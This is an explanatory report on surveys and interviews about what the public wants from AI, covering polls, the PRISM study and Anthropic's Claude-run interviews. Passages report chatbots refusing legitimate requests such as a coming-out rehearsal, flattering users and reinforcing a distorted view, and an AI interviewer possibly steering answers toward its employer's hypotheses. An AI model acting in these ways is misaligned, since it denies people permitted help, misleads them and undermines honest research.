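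Others may want a person to approve each important decision. In the Morning Consult poll, 79 per cent said that a person should always have the final say on using lethal force. A weapon with a working off switch could still break that rule by firing before anyone had approved the target. Approval can also be a formality, for instance if an officer has ten seconds to approve each target. Some people want AI excluded at an earlier stage. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 51 per cent opposed the military using AI to select targets, and 36 per cent supported it.

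A third group may mean democratic oversight, in which elected governments set limits for the companies. Seventy-one per cent of Anthropic's respondents wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, but people disagree about who should be in charge. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI, 28 per cent chose the tech industry, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president. In the Morning Consult poll, the institution most widely trusted with decisions about AI, an independent scientific or ethics board, had the support of only 22 per cent.

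### When the question includes a cost

Most of these questions offer a protection without mentioning its drawbacks, which makes it easy to agree. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 91 per cent of Americans thought it very or somewhat important to establish guardrails for AI. On a question that did mention a drawback, 86 per cent supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

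Support appears to hold even if development slows, but most respondents probably didn't see that as a drawback. In the same poll, 47 per cent wanted companies to slow down and another 30 per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

Naming a competing benefit makes more difference. When the Rutgers researchers asked people to choose between strict regulation because of AI's risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation, 59 per cent chose strict regulation and 25 per cent chose minimal regulation. In the Morning Consult poll, 81 per cent of Republicans wanted a human to make the final decision on lethal force. Yet 48 per cent of Republicans also said the United States must develop AI-controlled weapons to stay ahead of its adversaries, and only 34 per cent wanted to ban such weapons. A person can hold both views without contradiction,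 but a pollster who asked only about human control would miss how much Republicans care about military competition.

Another test is to tell people the objections before asking for their views. In July and August 2025, the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland gave 1,202 US adults briefings and the strongest arguments on both sides, which experts from each side had reviewed. The program's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that majorities found the objections convincing, including the argument that caution would hurt innovation, but larger majorities found the arguments for regulation convincing. In a national questionnaire in February 2026, the same group asked 2,509 adults about similar proposals without presenting any arguments.

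| Proposal | In favour after reading arguments, 2025 | In favour without arguments, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government test for new AI that makes important decisions about people | 79% | 78% |
| Government audits of such AI already in use | 78% | 74% |
| Labels on deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos) | 80% | 86% |
| Ban on deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 80% | 82% |
| Treaty against weapons that fire without human control | 74% | 79% |

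The two columns show answers from different people, and some of the wording changed, so differences of a few points mean little. Still, the high support in 2026 is probably not just a result of people overlooking the objections. But reading that a rule might hurt innovation is much easier than giving something up, and none of these respondents had to give anything up.

The number of options also affects the results. In the Maryland questionnaire, people could support both labels on deepfakes and a ban on them in campaign advertisements, and most did. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked people to choose a single policy for AI-generated images and audio in political advertisements, 45 per cent chose disclosure, 38 per cent a complete ban and 11 per cent no regulation. Evidently, many people who support disclosure when it is the only proposal would prefer something stricter.

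In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They asked whether AI requires regulation, and average agreement was well above the midpoint in every country. Respondents then chose between pairs of proposals that put safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or companies, and worked nationally or internationally. They were not asked about disclosure or a right to a human.

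Across the seven countries, people chose safety-first proposals roughly 56 per cent of the time and innovation-first ones 44 per cent, a gap of 12 percentage points. This understates the preference for safety, because in some pairs both proposals had the same aim. If each proposal's aim was drawn at random, about half the pairs would have been like this, and people would have chosen safety in about 62 per cent of the others. That is a clear majority, but well below the 80 or 90 per cent who support safeguards in questions with no competing goal. People chose proposals that gave authority to government only about 3 points more often than those that gave it to companies, so the preference for democratic oversight was much weaker than the preference for safety.

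### Party, age and use

The Rutgers researchers found that the share of Democrats confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 per cent between late 2024 and August 2026, while the share of Republicans rose from 45 to 56 per cent. Yet similar shares of both parties wanted strict regulation, at 62 per cent of Democrats and 57 per cent of Republicans. This is another reason not to infer people's values from their trust in AI.

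In the Maryland questionnaire, independents differed more from both parties than the parties did from each other. Support for labels on deepfakes was 89 per cent among Republicans, 88 per cent among Democrats and 76 per cent among independents. The parties were further apart in a Quinnipiac University poll, in which 84 per cent of Democrats and 67 per cent of Republicans said businesses are not open enough about their use of AI.

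Whether older or younger people are more concerned depends on the question. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60 about the speed of AI development. But in a spring 2026 Fox News poll, 84 per cent of voters aged 65 and over said it was extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation, compared with 69 per cent of those under 30. Older people were also somewhat keener on disclosure in Pew's healthcare survey. In Quinnipiac's poll, 58 per cent of respondents born between 1997 and 2008 opposed the military using AI surveillance for security purposes, compared with 36 per cent of baby boomers.

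People who use AI a lot worry less about it but want much the same rules. In Anthropic's survey, 46 per cent of those who used AI daily at work were at least "somewhat worried" about cognitive dependency, in which people lose the ability to think for themselves, compared with 62 per cent of those who never used it at work. People who used AI every day both at work and at home supported government involvement about as much as the public did (74 per cent against 71). They were disproportionately young, male and quick to adopt new technology, which may explain their lower level of worry more than their experience with AI does.

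## What people ask for in their own words

Polls show how people react to the rules they are offered, but not what they would have asked for unprompted. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale studied 1,500 people's own instructions to an AI. Nearly half asked for truthfulness, more than twice as many as asked for any other single thing. Only 2 per cent asked for privacy, which scores highly in surveys that give people a list of options.

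### The PRISM survey

The instructions come from a survey described in Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues' *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). They recruited English speakers through Prolific between 22 November and 22 December 2023 and paid them £9 an hour. They aimed for 300 people each in the United States and the United Kingdom, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. They then ran 33 separate studies in other countries to keep Europeans and North Americans, who dominate Prolific, from filling the remaining places.

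The participants were originally from 75 countries, but 42 per cent were from the United States or the United Kingdom. About 65 per cent described themselves as white and 59 per cent had a degree. Only 60 were from Asia outside the Middle East, and 91 of the 118 Africans were from South Africa. The sample is more varied than most in this field, but it is not representative of the world's population.

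The question began, "Imagine you are instructing an AI language model how to behave." Participants had two to five sentences to describe the characteristics, personality traits or features the AI should always show. They could also name unwanted behaviour and say how the AI should adapt to settings such as professional help and storytelling.

This wording lets people name any value, but it still influences their answers. A person who has just read "personality traits" will probably think of politeness before data protection. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that some of the 12 per cent who asked for an AI that adapts to the user or the situation were following a suggestion in the question.

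### How the answers became percentages

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale first had a language model create categories as it read the answers, but these became too broad or repeated each other. They then adapted the codebook from ValueCompass, the Schwartz-based framework of Shen and colleagues, to suit chatbots. They added codes for human likeness and for seeking a relationship with the user, and changed three existing ones. For example, "social order" became a code for guardrails, the limits on what a chatbot will say or do.

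One researcher coded every answer. She gave a value 1 if the respondent asked for it, −1 if they asked for the opposite, and 0 if the answer was mixed or unclear. A second person independently coded a tenth of the answers, and the two reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.49. Kappa compares the share of decisions on which two coders agree (*p*ₒ) with the share on which they would agree by chance (*p*ₑ):

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

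Suppose each coder finds politeness in 30 of 150 answers. By chance they would agree on 68 per cent of the answers, mostly because both would leave the code out. A kappa of 0.49 would then mean that they agree on 84 per cent, but that the second coder marked only about 18 of the 30 answers the first coder marked. The actual 0.49 is a weighted average across all the codes, and the coders differed notably over friendliness and customisation.

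A language model also coded all 1,500 answers and agreed with the first coder about as closely as the second human coder did. The model assigned more codes overall, but nine of its ten most common values were also among the first coder's top ten. She had seen the model's results before she did her own full coding, so their agreement is not an independent check. The rough order of the values is more reliable than the exact percentages.

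Truthfulness would probably rank first under any sensible coding of the answers. When Kirk and colleagues counted adjectives in the same answers, "factual" was the most common with 221 uses, followed by "accurate" with 113.

| Value | What the code covers | Asked for it | Share of respondents | Asked for the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Relying on accurate, verifiable facts | 729 | 49% | 0 |
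| Help and friendship | Supporting people, being kind or caring | 348 | 23% | 6 |
| Usefulness | Solving people's problems | 334 | 22% | 0 |
| Politeness | Being polite | 331 | 22% | 4 |
| Safety | Keeping people free from danger | 319 | 21% | 0 |
| Interpretability | Being easy to understand, with suitable confidence | 291 | 19% | 1 |
| Prudence | Judging information critically | 276 | 18% | 0 |
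| Honesty | Being truthful in words and actions | 140 | 9% | 0 |
| Human likeness | Speaking and acting like a person | 131 | 9% | 76 |
| Guardrails | Keeping to rules, norms and moderation | 106 | 7% | 38 |
| Privacy | Protecting the user's personal information | 30 | 2% | 4 |
| Influence | Taking a position and trying to sway users | 12 | 1% | 265 |

The gap between truthfulness and honesty depends on a fine distinction in how answers were coded. The researchers gave the language model an invented example answer in which someone wants AI "to tell the truth", and they coded it as truthfulness. But someone who writes this could just as well mean that AI should not lie. Some of the 49 per cent coded as asking for truthfulness may therefore have been asking for honesty, and the 9 per cent for honesty is probably too low.

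### What people meant by truth

Most of the people who asked for truth did not explain what they meant. They wrote that answers should be factual, correct or accurate, and some added that AI should be neutral. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found several different ideas among those who said more:

- Some wanted AI to present all sides of a question so that they could form their own opinion.
- Others wanted reputable sources, and a few specified the consensus of experts.
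- A smaller group trusted a process, such as peer review or fact-checking.
- Some wanted to hear the truth even if it was unpopular or politically incorrect.
- Many wanted AI to admit when it was unsure, and not to make up an answer.

These ideas seldom conflict in everyday use. Under all of them, an AI should answer 1989 when someone asks when the Berlin Wall fell. But suppose a parent asks whether childhood vaccines cause autism. For someone who wants expert consensus, a truthful answer is no, with references to the large studies that found no link. Another respondent wanted AI to give different worldviews "equal weight". An AI that followed this instruction would present the case for a link alongside the case against it and let the parent decide.

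No answer can satisfy both people. Asking the AI to admit uncertainty wouldn't help, because the two would disagree about how uncertain the matter is. Someone who wants unpopular truths might also take the expert answer as a sign of censorship. One user in a separate check of 50 PRISM conversations dismissed correct replies about COVID vaccines as propaganda.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that people who ask for truthfulness define it in different and possibly incompatible ways. Their conclusion rests on the minority who explained the word, and they don't report how many people held each view. Without a follow-up question, it's unclear whether someone who wrote only "be factual" had a definite idea of truth in mind or had never thought about what should happen when sources disagree.

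### Clear wording and control over decisions

Most of the 291 people (19 per cent) counted under interpretability simply wanted clear or concise text. Some wanted AI to be open about its methods or sources. The category also included requests for AI to admit uncertainty, which the researchers counted under prudence as well. They did not count these wishes separately, but the share who wanted to understand how AI reaches its answers must be below 19 per cent, possibly far below.

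People may still care how AI works. The respondents were thinking about a chatbot's character, and people have little reason to wonder how a chatbot chose the ingredients for a recipe, but much more reason to ask how their bank decided to refuse them a loan.

In the codebook, "autonomy" means that an AI operates "independently without human control". Of its four mentions, one was in favour and three were against. A separate code for an AI that makes its own decisions or has its own opinions drew 12 mentions, eight of them negative. Both codes are about machine autonomy, so these small counts don't measure how many people want to decide things for themselves.

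The 265 respondents (18 per cent) who opposed "influence" wanted to make their own decisions, complained about bias, or did both. These can be different concerns, because a neutral system could still take a decision out of someone's hands.

Codes drawn from the answers might have kept these wishes separate. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people who were at least somewhat willing to involve AI in a task how they would want it done. The researchers developed eight codes from the answers, one of which was human oversight and control. Because the question was about AI doing a job, people were more likely to think about supervision than if they had been asked about a chatbot's personality.

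### Human likeness and guardrails

Nobody asked for an untruthful AI, but people did ask for opposite things on other matters. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale measure this with a controversy score, which divides the smaller camp by everyone who mentioned the value:

controversy = min(positive, negative) / total mentions

Of the 229 people who brought up human likeness, 131 were in favour, 76 were against and 22 had mixed views. Dividing the smaller side by the total shows how evenly opinion was split, and here it gives 76 / 229 = 0.33. The highest possible score is 0.5, for an even split with no mixed views. Influence scores 12 / 282 = 0.04, because almost everyone who brought it up was against it.

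The score is unreliable for values that few people mentioned. "Spiritual life" scored 0.5 because one person was for it and one against. The score also leaves out everyone who did not mention the value. For human likeness, that was 1,271 of the 1,500 respondents, and the 76 who opposed it were about 5 per cent of the sample.

Supporters of human likeness mostly wanted a friendly or warm chatbot that did not sound like a robot. Some wanted emotional support, and a few wanted it even though they knew the feelings would not be real. One wrote that "a false compassion would go a long way". Opponents wanted AI to remain distant. Some found a human manner creepy or feared that chatbots would replace human relationships.

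Part of this disagreement may come from how the answers were coded. A friendly chatbot that is open about being a machine would satisfy both a person who wants AI to be friendly and a person who doesn't want it to pretend to be human. Kirk and colleagues found both kinds of request in another part of the survey, where people could name anything missing from a list. People actually disagree only when one wants AI to sound human and another doesn't. Even then, some respondents made their rule conditional, saying for instance that AI should never sound human unless the user asks it to.

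The disagreement over guardrails is harder to resolve. Of the 162 people who mentioned them, 106 were in favour, 18 had mixed views and 38 were against, a controversy score of 0.23. Supporters wanted to prevent harm, while opponents complained of censorship, political correctness and watered-down answers, often without saying which content they wanted AI to stop withholding. People with mixed views described guardrails that had gone wrong. For example, a chatbot refused to play a transphobic parent for a user who wanted to rehearse coming out to theirs. Many in this group wanted a warning that they could override.

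Although 319 people asked AI to keep people safe and nobody asked for the opposite, respondents disagreed about the restrictions meant to achieve that goal. A survey that lists only "safety" would miss this disagreement. Better wording can't remove it either, because a chatbot must either answer a dangerous question or refuse, and each choice will anger someone.

### Differences by gender, education and region

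Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale looked for differences between groups without predicting any in advance. Their models estimate how much more or less likely a group was to mention a value, with other traits held constant.

| Group | More likely to ask for | Less likely to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Men | – | Help and friendship (12 points), politeness (6), creativity (4) |
| People with a graduate or professional degree | Prudence (12 points), truthfulness (11), diverse viewpoints (7) | Help and friendship (9 points), politeness (about 10) |
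| Latin Americans | – | Truthfulness (13 points) |
| People in Germanic Europe | Prudence (more than 20 points) | – |
| People in Nordic countries | Customisation (19 points) | – |

Some of these gaps are large, but they are hypotheses for other studies to test. The researchers used the same answers to choose which groups to keep in each model and then to test them, which makes chance differences look more convincing than they are. They also examined many groups and 13 values, so a few differences would pass the usual significance test by chance. Such findings can also depend on how the answers are grouped. Men, for example, seemed more hostile to guardrails when the researchers combined mixed and negative views, but the difference was no longer significant when they left mixed views out.

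People who mention a value less often do not necessarily care about it less. Latin Americans, for example, may care about truth as much as anyone but have been thinking about something else when they answered. The differences by education are more consistent. Graduates mentioned three values related to careful judgement more often than non-graduates, and two related to warmth less often. This could mean that they want a different kind of AI, or that they use it for different work.

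### Why privacy almost disappears

In the survey by Jakesch and colleagues, more than 60 per cent of the American public put privacy among their five most important values. In PRISM, 30 out of 1,500 people asked for it. The difference in method probably explains most of this gap, though different samples and dates may explain a little of it.

People answering an open question have to think of a value such as privacy themselves, rather than just recognise on a list that it matters, and most write only a few sentences. PRISM respondents asked for fewer than three of the codebook's 51 values on average. If they had chosen at random, each value would have appeared in about 5 per cent of answers, compared with 42 per cent if people picked five values at random from a list of twelve.

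Privacy was also a poor fit for the question, because it depends largely on what a company does with people's data, and respondents were describing how a chatbot should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale add that people may leave out things they take for granted. Privacy did come up when Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate a list of qualities and add anything that was missing. Of the 332 people who wrote something, some wanted AI to keep their information confidential or not to spy on them.

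Largely the same people gave open answers and rated a list of qualities, so the two methods can be compared. For the ratings, participants moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how far they agreed that each quality was important. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports the averages for 1,396 of them. The table pairs each quality with the closest code from the open answers, though some matches are loose.

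| Quality on the slider | Average importance | Closest code in the open answers | Share who asked for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and relevant | 89.6 | Usefulness | 22% |
| Factual and informative | 88.7 | Truthfulness | 49% |
| Well written and coherent | 86.8 | Interpretability | 19% |
| Safe | 80.5 | Safety | 21% |
| Covers several viewpoints | 76.0 | Diverse viewpoints | 10% |
| Creative and inspiring | 69.8 | Creativity | 9% |

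Only one respondent in ten asked for several viewpoints unprompted, yet when respondents rated this on a slider, the average was 76 out of 100. Most people who didn't mention it must therefore have thought it at least fairly important. Facts and helpfulness got almost the same slider rating because both are near the top of the scale, but far more people mentioned truthfulness than helpfulness in the open answers. The open question is better for finding out what people think of first, and the sliders are better for finding out whether they care about something they didn't mention.

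Participants gave their lowest average rating, 54, to the statement that AI should reflect their own values or culture. Ratings of this statement varied widely around the middle of the scale, so people disagreed about whether AI should share their values.

These answers date from 2023, when many participants had little experience of chatbots. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited the participants back in September 2025, and 530 took part. The share who used chatbots every day had risen from 5 to 32 per cent. When shown their old instructions, 92 per cent agreed that these still represented what they wanted.

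That test is easy to pass, because someone whose answer left out privacy could agree with every word of it without noticing the omission. When the researchers let people edit their answers, 47 per cent did, though usually not by much. Personalised guidance was the only group of wishes that clearly became more common, rising from 42 to 50 per cent. The starting figure is far above the 12 per cent that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found for customisation, although both figures come from the 2023 answers. They differ partly because the follow-up's category was broader and included wanting AI to be knowledgeable and helpful. This is another reason to treat any single percentage from open answers with caution.

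### Whether training erases the differences

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that RLHF erases all this variety because developers combine everyone's choices in one reward model. They analysed what people wrote but did not train a reward model, so their data show that people want different things but not whether training erases those differences.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives an example in which 60 per cent of raters prefer direct answers and 40 per cent prefer careful caveats. In the simplest case, a model trained on their combined choices will learn to be direct with everyone.

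With more than two kinds of answer, the majority can lose as well. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) contains a proof that standard reward training ranks answers by their Borda count when raters differ in ways the model cannot see. An answer's Borda count is the share of comparisons it would win against the alternatives. Take three answers to the question about vaccines and autism:

- Answer A gives only the expert consensus.
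- Answer B gives the consensus and briefly explains why some people doubt it.
- Answer C gives both sides equal weight.

Suppose 55 per cent of raters rank answer A first, B second and C third, while the other 45 per cent rank B first, C second and A third. A wins 55 per cent of its comparisons with each rival, so its Borda count, the average share of comparisons it wins, is 0.55. B wins 45 per cent of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, so its Borda count is 0.725. The reward model will therefore rank B first even though most raters prefer A.

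*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists both dissatisfied majorities and erased minorities as failures to expect. In this example, though, B is nobody's last choice, and many people would call it a fair compromise. Averaging does the most damage when no compromise exists, as when a chatbot must either answer a request or refuse it.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also argue that comparisons between pairs of answers cannot capture conditional wishes, such as never swearing unless the user asks for it. This part of their argument is weaker, because a reward model scores each answer together with the user's request and so can learn which requests make swearing welcome. But a single reward model can't favor different answers for two people who write the same words, unless something else in the conversation shows what each of them wants.

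They also suggest that chatbots still make things up because current methods fail to identify what people want. But developers hardly need a survey to know that users prefer true answers. Raters cannot reward accuracy they are unable to recognise, and developers may not know how to build a chatbot that answers accurately.

*PRISM-X* reports the most direct test so far. The researchers trained one version of a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the pooled ratings of all PRISM participants, and another to adapt to each participant's own ratings. Without knowing which model was which, the 530 returning participants then compared these two versions with the original model and with one that was given a written description of the user.

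Participants only slightly preferred the personalised version to the pooled one, which suggests that pooling erased little that mattered to them. They chose the personalised version's first reply as the best in 31.8 per cent of trials, the pooled version's in 28.5 per cent and the original model's in 22 per cent. After longer conversations, they rated the personalised version only 1.5 points higher than the pooled one on a 100-point scale. The researchers had thought that training on people who want contradictory things might make the model worse for each of them, but they found no such effect.

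The experiment used direct preference optimisation, a close relative of RLHF that learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Each person gave ratings in only about six conversations. Chen and colleagues found that people differed consistently in what they rated highly, but six conversations were too few to measure one person's tastes well. In their analysis, personal information improved predictions of which reply someone would prefer by at most 0.13 percentage points. The small advantage of personalisation could therefore mean that people's tastes are mostly alike, or that the model had too little data to learn from.

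An average can also hide a minority's losses. On average, the two trained versions behaved more like a friend seeking a relationship than the two untrained ones, by 0.63 points on a ten-point scale. In the 2023 answers, 43 people had asked for an AI that seeks a relationship with the user and 15 had asked for one that does not. Training moved the model towards what the larger group wanted, as Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale would predict. To find out how this affected the smaller group, researchers would need to compare its ratings with everyone else's, and the group would need to have many more than 15 people.

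## Interviews about what people hope for and fear from AI

Most of the PRISM respondents who asked for truth didn't explain what they meant by it, and nobody could ask them afterwards. Interviewers can ask, but interviews are so expensive that researchers usually settle for small samples. In December 2025, Anthropic had its Claude model do the interviewing. Over one week, Claude interviewed 80,508 of its users, in 159 countries and 70 languages, in conversations meant to take 10 to 15 minutes. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, describes this as probably the largest qualitative study ever. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* calls the claim plausible, but cautions against comparing these conversations with earlier large projects, such as an archive of more than 50,000 genocide testimonies.

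### How the AI interviewer worked

Claude asked everyone what they had last used a chatbot for, what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had ever taken a step towards that, and then whether AI might develop in ways contrary to their vision or what they valued. Between these main questions, it asked follow-up questions based on each person's answers.

The follow-up questions changed what people said they wanted. Many first talked about productivity, and mentioned their families or free time only when Claude asked what being more productive would let them do. An office worker in Colombia said that working faster had let her cook with her mother. A form with a single text box would probably not have captured this, but a person's recorded hope could also depend on how far Claude pressed them.

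One participant published their whole interview with Claude as *anthropic research subject #80,508*. They wanted help with planning and research for side projects, and compared the role they wanted to conducting a symphony. Claude called this "a powerful image" and kept returning to it. When the participant said that a coding tool made them feel in control, Claude replied that control seemed really important to them and asked what had kept them in "the conductor role". By the time Claude asked about unwelcome developments, control was the obvious thing to talk about. The participant may have cared about control all along, but we can't tell from this transcript whether they would have raised it without encouragement.

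Claude also sorted the finished interviews into categories. It gave each person one main hope but as many concerns as they had raised, because people tended to describe several worries (2.3 on average). The percentages for hopes therefore add up to about 100, while those for concerns add up to roughly twice that. Because of this difference, the top concern's higher percentage than the top hope's doesn't show that fear outweighs hope.

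Counting only one hope per person also leaves out other benefits people mentioned. Learning was the main hope of 8 per cent of interviewees, but 33 per cent mentioned it as a benefit at some point.

### The leading hopes and concerns

The most common hope was "professional excellence" (19 per cent), which mostly meant handing routine work to AI to concentrate on more demanding work. The next most common were personal transformation, including emotional support and better health (14 per cent), help managing daily life (14 per cent), more free time (11 per cent) and financial independence (10 per cent). Only 9 per cent mainly wanted AI to solve problems such as disease or poverty. Claude asked what AI would do "for you", which encouraged personal answers.

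The table shows the concerns that bear most closely on values, along with jobs for comparison.

| Concern | What it covered | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | Invented facts, fake citations, time lost to checking | 27% |
| Jobs and the economy | Unemployment, stagnant wages, inequality | 22% |
| Loss of autonomy | AI deciding without oversight, people becoming passive, forced adoption | 22% |
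| Cognitive atrophy | Loss of skills and critical thinking | 16% |
| Surveillance and privacy | Tracking, profiling, misuse of data | 13% |
| Overrestriction | Excessive safety measures, blocked legitimate uses | 12% |
| Wellbeing and dependency | Isolation, compulsive use, preferring AI to people | 11% |
| Sycophancy | Agreeing too readily, encouraging delusions | 11% |

Unreliability was the most common worry, but many people mentioned it alongside others. Concern about jobs was the best predictor of how someone felt about AI overall. In a second analysis of the same interviews, Claude counted any substantial mention of AI's errors getting in the way of good decisions, and the figure for unreliability rose to 37 per cent.

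Of the people who worried about unreliability, 79 per cent had experienced it or seen it happen to someone else. The same was true of 46 per cent of those who worried about cognitive atrophy and about 40 per cent of those who worried about emotional dependence. Teachers reported signs of cognitive atrophy more often than students did (24 per cent against 16), presumably because the teachers had noticed it in their students.

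### Hope and fear in the same person

A lawyer in Israel told Claude that AI saved time reviewing contracts, and in the same answer worried about losing the ability to read them unaided. Anthropic found many such cases. Its researchers paired five benefits with five harms, such as learning with cognitive atrophy and emotional support with emotional dependence. In every pair, people who mentioned the benefit were more likely than average to mention the harm.

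The link was strongest for emotional support. Sixteen per cent of interviewees mentioned emotional support, 12 per cent mentioned dependence, and 22 per cent mentioned at least one of them, so about 6 per cent (16 + 12 − 22) must have mentioned both. That is three times the roughly 2 per cent (0.16 × 0.12) we would expect if the two were unrelated. But more than 60 per cent of the people who valued emotional support said nothing about dependence, so Anthropic's summary that hope and alarm coexist "within each person" is too strong.

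The order of the questions probably explains part of the link. Claude asked people for a hope and then for developments that would go against it, so someone who had just described AI comforting them at night would be likely to think of how that could go wrong. Anthropic argues that this would have affected all five pairs about equally, whereas the pairs occurred between 1.6 and 3 times as often as expected by chance. But the effect could differ between pairs, because dependence is an obvious way for emotional support to turn out badly, while a person who hopes to start a business with AI has less reason to think next of layoffs. The link could also arise partly because people who talk at length are likely to mention more benefits and more harms.

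Hybrid Horizons' *What do you want from AI?* points out that, in the study's appendix, the average correlation between benefit and harm was 0.20 when people described their own experience but 0.07 when they were speculating. Hybrid Horizons concludes that people discover the downsides of AI by using it. That may be right, but people describing real events are also more likely to include the bad parts than people imagining the future.

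### Goals for AI and values in AI

The hopes in Anthropic's study are nearly all goals, so they provide very little evidence about how people want AI to behave. For example, two people who both want AI to free up their evenings could disagree about whether it should ask before sending an email in their name, which is a question about values.

The concerns are more useful for this, especially unreliability and sycophancy, which are about AI's own answers. People who complained of unreliability presumably want AI to be accurate, and some also want it to admit mistakes. An employee in Brazil had to take photographs to convince a chatbot that it was wrong. Complaints about sycophancy are more about honesty. One American said that Claude had reinforced a distorted view of their family and "should have been more critical of me", which is as direct a request about behaviour as any Anthropic quotes.

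Almost as many people complained that AI is too agreeable as complained that it is too restricted. A chatbot could address both complaints by being blunt with users and rarely refusing their requests. Together, the complaints suggest that quite a few users dislike being humoured or protected.

It is harder to say what the 22 per cent who worried about autonomy want, because the worry covers several different problems. An AI that makes decisions without oversight has too much autonomy. People who become passive lose some of their own, which could happen even if they approve every decision. Forced adoption is usually the fault of an employer or a company, and changing a chatbot's behaviour would not fix it. The participant who published their transcript objected more specifically to tools that rewrite the user's instructions: "If I'm not driving the conversation, why am I in it?"

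People who share a fear about how AI will affect them, such as declining skills or emotional dependence, could want opposite designs. A student afraid of forgetting how to write might want a chatbot to withhold help until they have written a draft. Another with the same fear might want full answers on request and plan to use the chatbot less often. The second student would find the first one's ideal chatbot overly restrictive. Someone who fears becoming attached to a chatbot may want it to be colder, or may want it to stay warm and encourage them to call a friend.

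Interpretability is not among the thirteen main concerns Anthropic reports or the smaller ones it names, such as bias and environmental harm. Some interviewees may still have asked how AI reaches its answers, as Claude could have classified those remarks under unreliability or governance.

Claude did sometimes ask directly how AI should behave. In the published transcript, a participant described a chatbot that had encouraged them to dwell on their insecurities while they were ill and stressed. Claude asked what responsible AI would look like in such moments. The participant wanted more protection for inexperienced users and for anyone under 18, but warned that safety systems can be heavy-handed. Claude's question was a follow-up to one person's story, and the study would tell us much more about values if Claude had asked all 80,508 people the same thing.

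### Criticism of the method

Everyone in the study had a Claude account and chose to accept the invitation. *Before You Cite That Study* points out that the tool's findings will reflect what Claude users think, "a very specific slice of humanity". People who have given up on AI, or never tried it, are largely absent. Anthropic acknowledges that its interviewees had already found AI useful enough to keep using it. The day after publication, it changed a sentence about how "people" view AI to refer only to interviewees.

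Claude conducted the interviews, sorted them and chose representative quotations, so a blind spot in the model could affect all three stages. Anthropic's researchers then analysed the results and checked the quotations they published for identifying details. *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), Anthropic's follow-up on the same interviews, warns that Claude inferred facts such as people's occupations from passing remarks and could have got them wrong. It recommends confirming the findings with structured surveys.

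The instructions to participants may also have affected the totals. In the published transcript, Claude began by asking the participant not to share private matters such as health details. Some people who had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot may have taken this as a reason not to mention it, in which case the 11 per cent figure is too low.

Cotter, De and Kumar (2026), in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions*, object to the idea of an AI interviewer. They argue that people decide what to share partly based on who is asking. For example, someone who grew up poor may talk more freely about debt with an interviewer from a similar background. Claude has no background, and Cotter and colleagues think it cannot reflect on how its own assumptions affect a conversation. A reader, Fadi Najadat, replied in a comment that human researchers would find it extremely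 difficult to interview 80,000 people in so many languages.

That reply doesn't address their more practical complaint that Anthropic did not disclose the prompts or hypotheses behind Claude's follow-up questions. In an earlier test of the tool, Anthropic (2025) had included its hypotheses about each group of interviewees in Claude's instructions. An interviewer given its employer's hypotheses can steer people towards answers that fit them, even if nobody intends that.

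Direct evidence on how AI compares with human interviewers is scarce. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text interview with either a person or an AI about times they had needed help with their studies. The AI asked more than twice as many questions in a similar amount of time and collected about 65 per cent more text. The researchers found no difference in how specific the answers were, but their sample was too small to rule out a gap of up to three quarters of a point on a five-point scale. Only students interviewed by the AI skipped questions.

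These results are encouraging for AI interviewers, with some reservations. Guven and colleagues used a much smaller model than Claude, and they discarded the AI's four interviews from the first day because it had malfunctioned. They measured how much people said and in how much detail, which would not show whether the interviewer had suggested ideas to them. They also did not compare the AI with a plain written form. One reader of Hybrid Horizons' article, who had run large surveys inside other products, reported that simple open questions also drew intensely personal answers.

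### Professionals and the wider public

Anthropic's earlier test involved 1,250 professionals: 1,000 from a general mix of occupations, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative work. The company recruited them through crowdwork platforms rather than only from Claude users who responded to a pop-up. It also published the transcripts, which lets outsiders check the analysis but put some interviewees' privacy at risk. Li (2026) demonstrated this risk in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* by using AI tools to identify some of the scientists.

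Reliability was an even bigger issue for the scientists than for the 81,000 Claude users. In 79 per cent of their interviews, trust and reliability were the main barrier to using AI. This may be partly because mistakes can do serious damage in research, but Anthropic had also told the interviewer to explore scientists' trust in AI and their barriers to adopting it. One economist complained that they could not rely on AI to avoid "hallucinating, or to put it bluntly, lying". People who talk like this may be asking for both accuracy and honesty without separating them.

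All 125 creative professionals interviewed said they wanted to remain in control of their work, but many admitted that AI had sometimes made the creative decisions. One artist said the work was 60 per cent AI and 40 per cent their own ideas. When people say in interviews that they want control, they may therefore be describing an ideal they don't always live up to.

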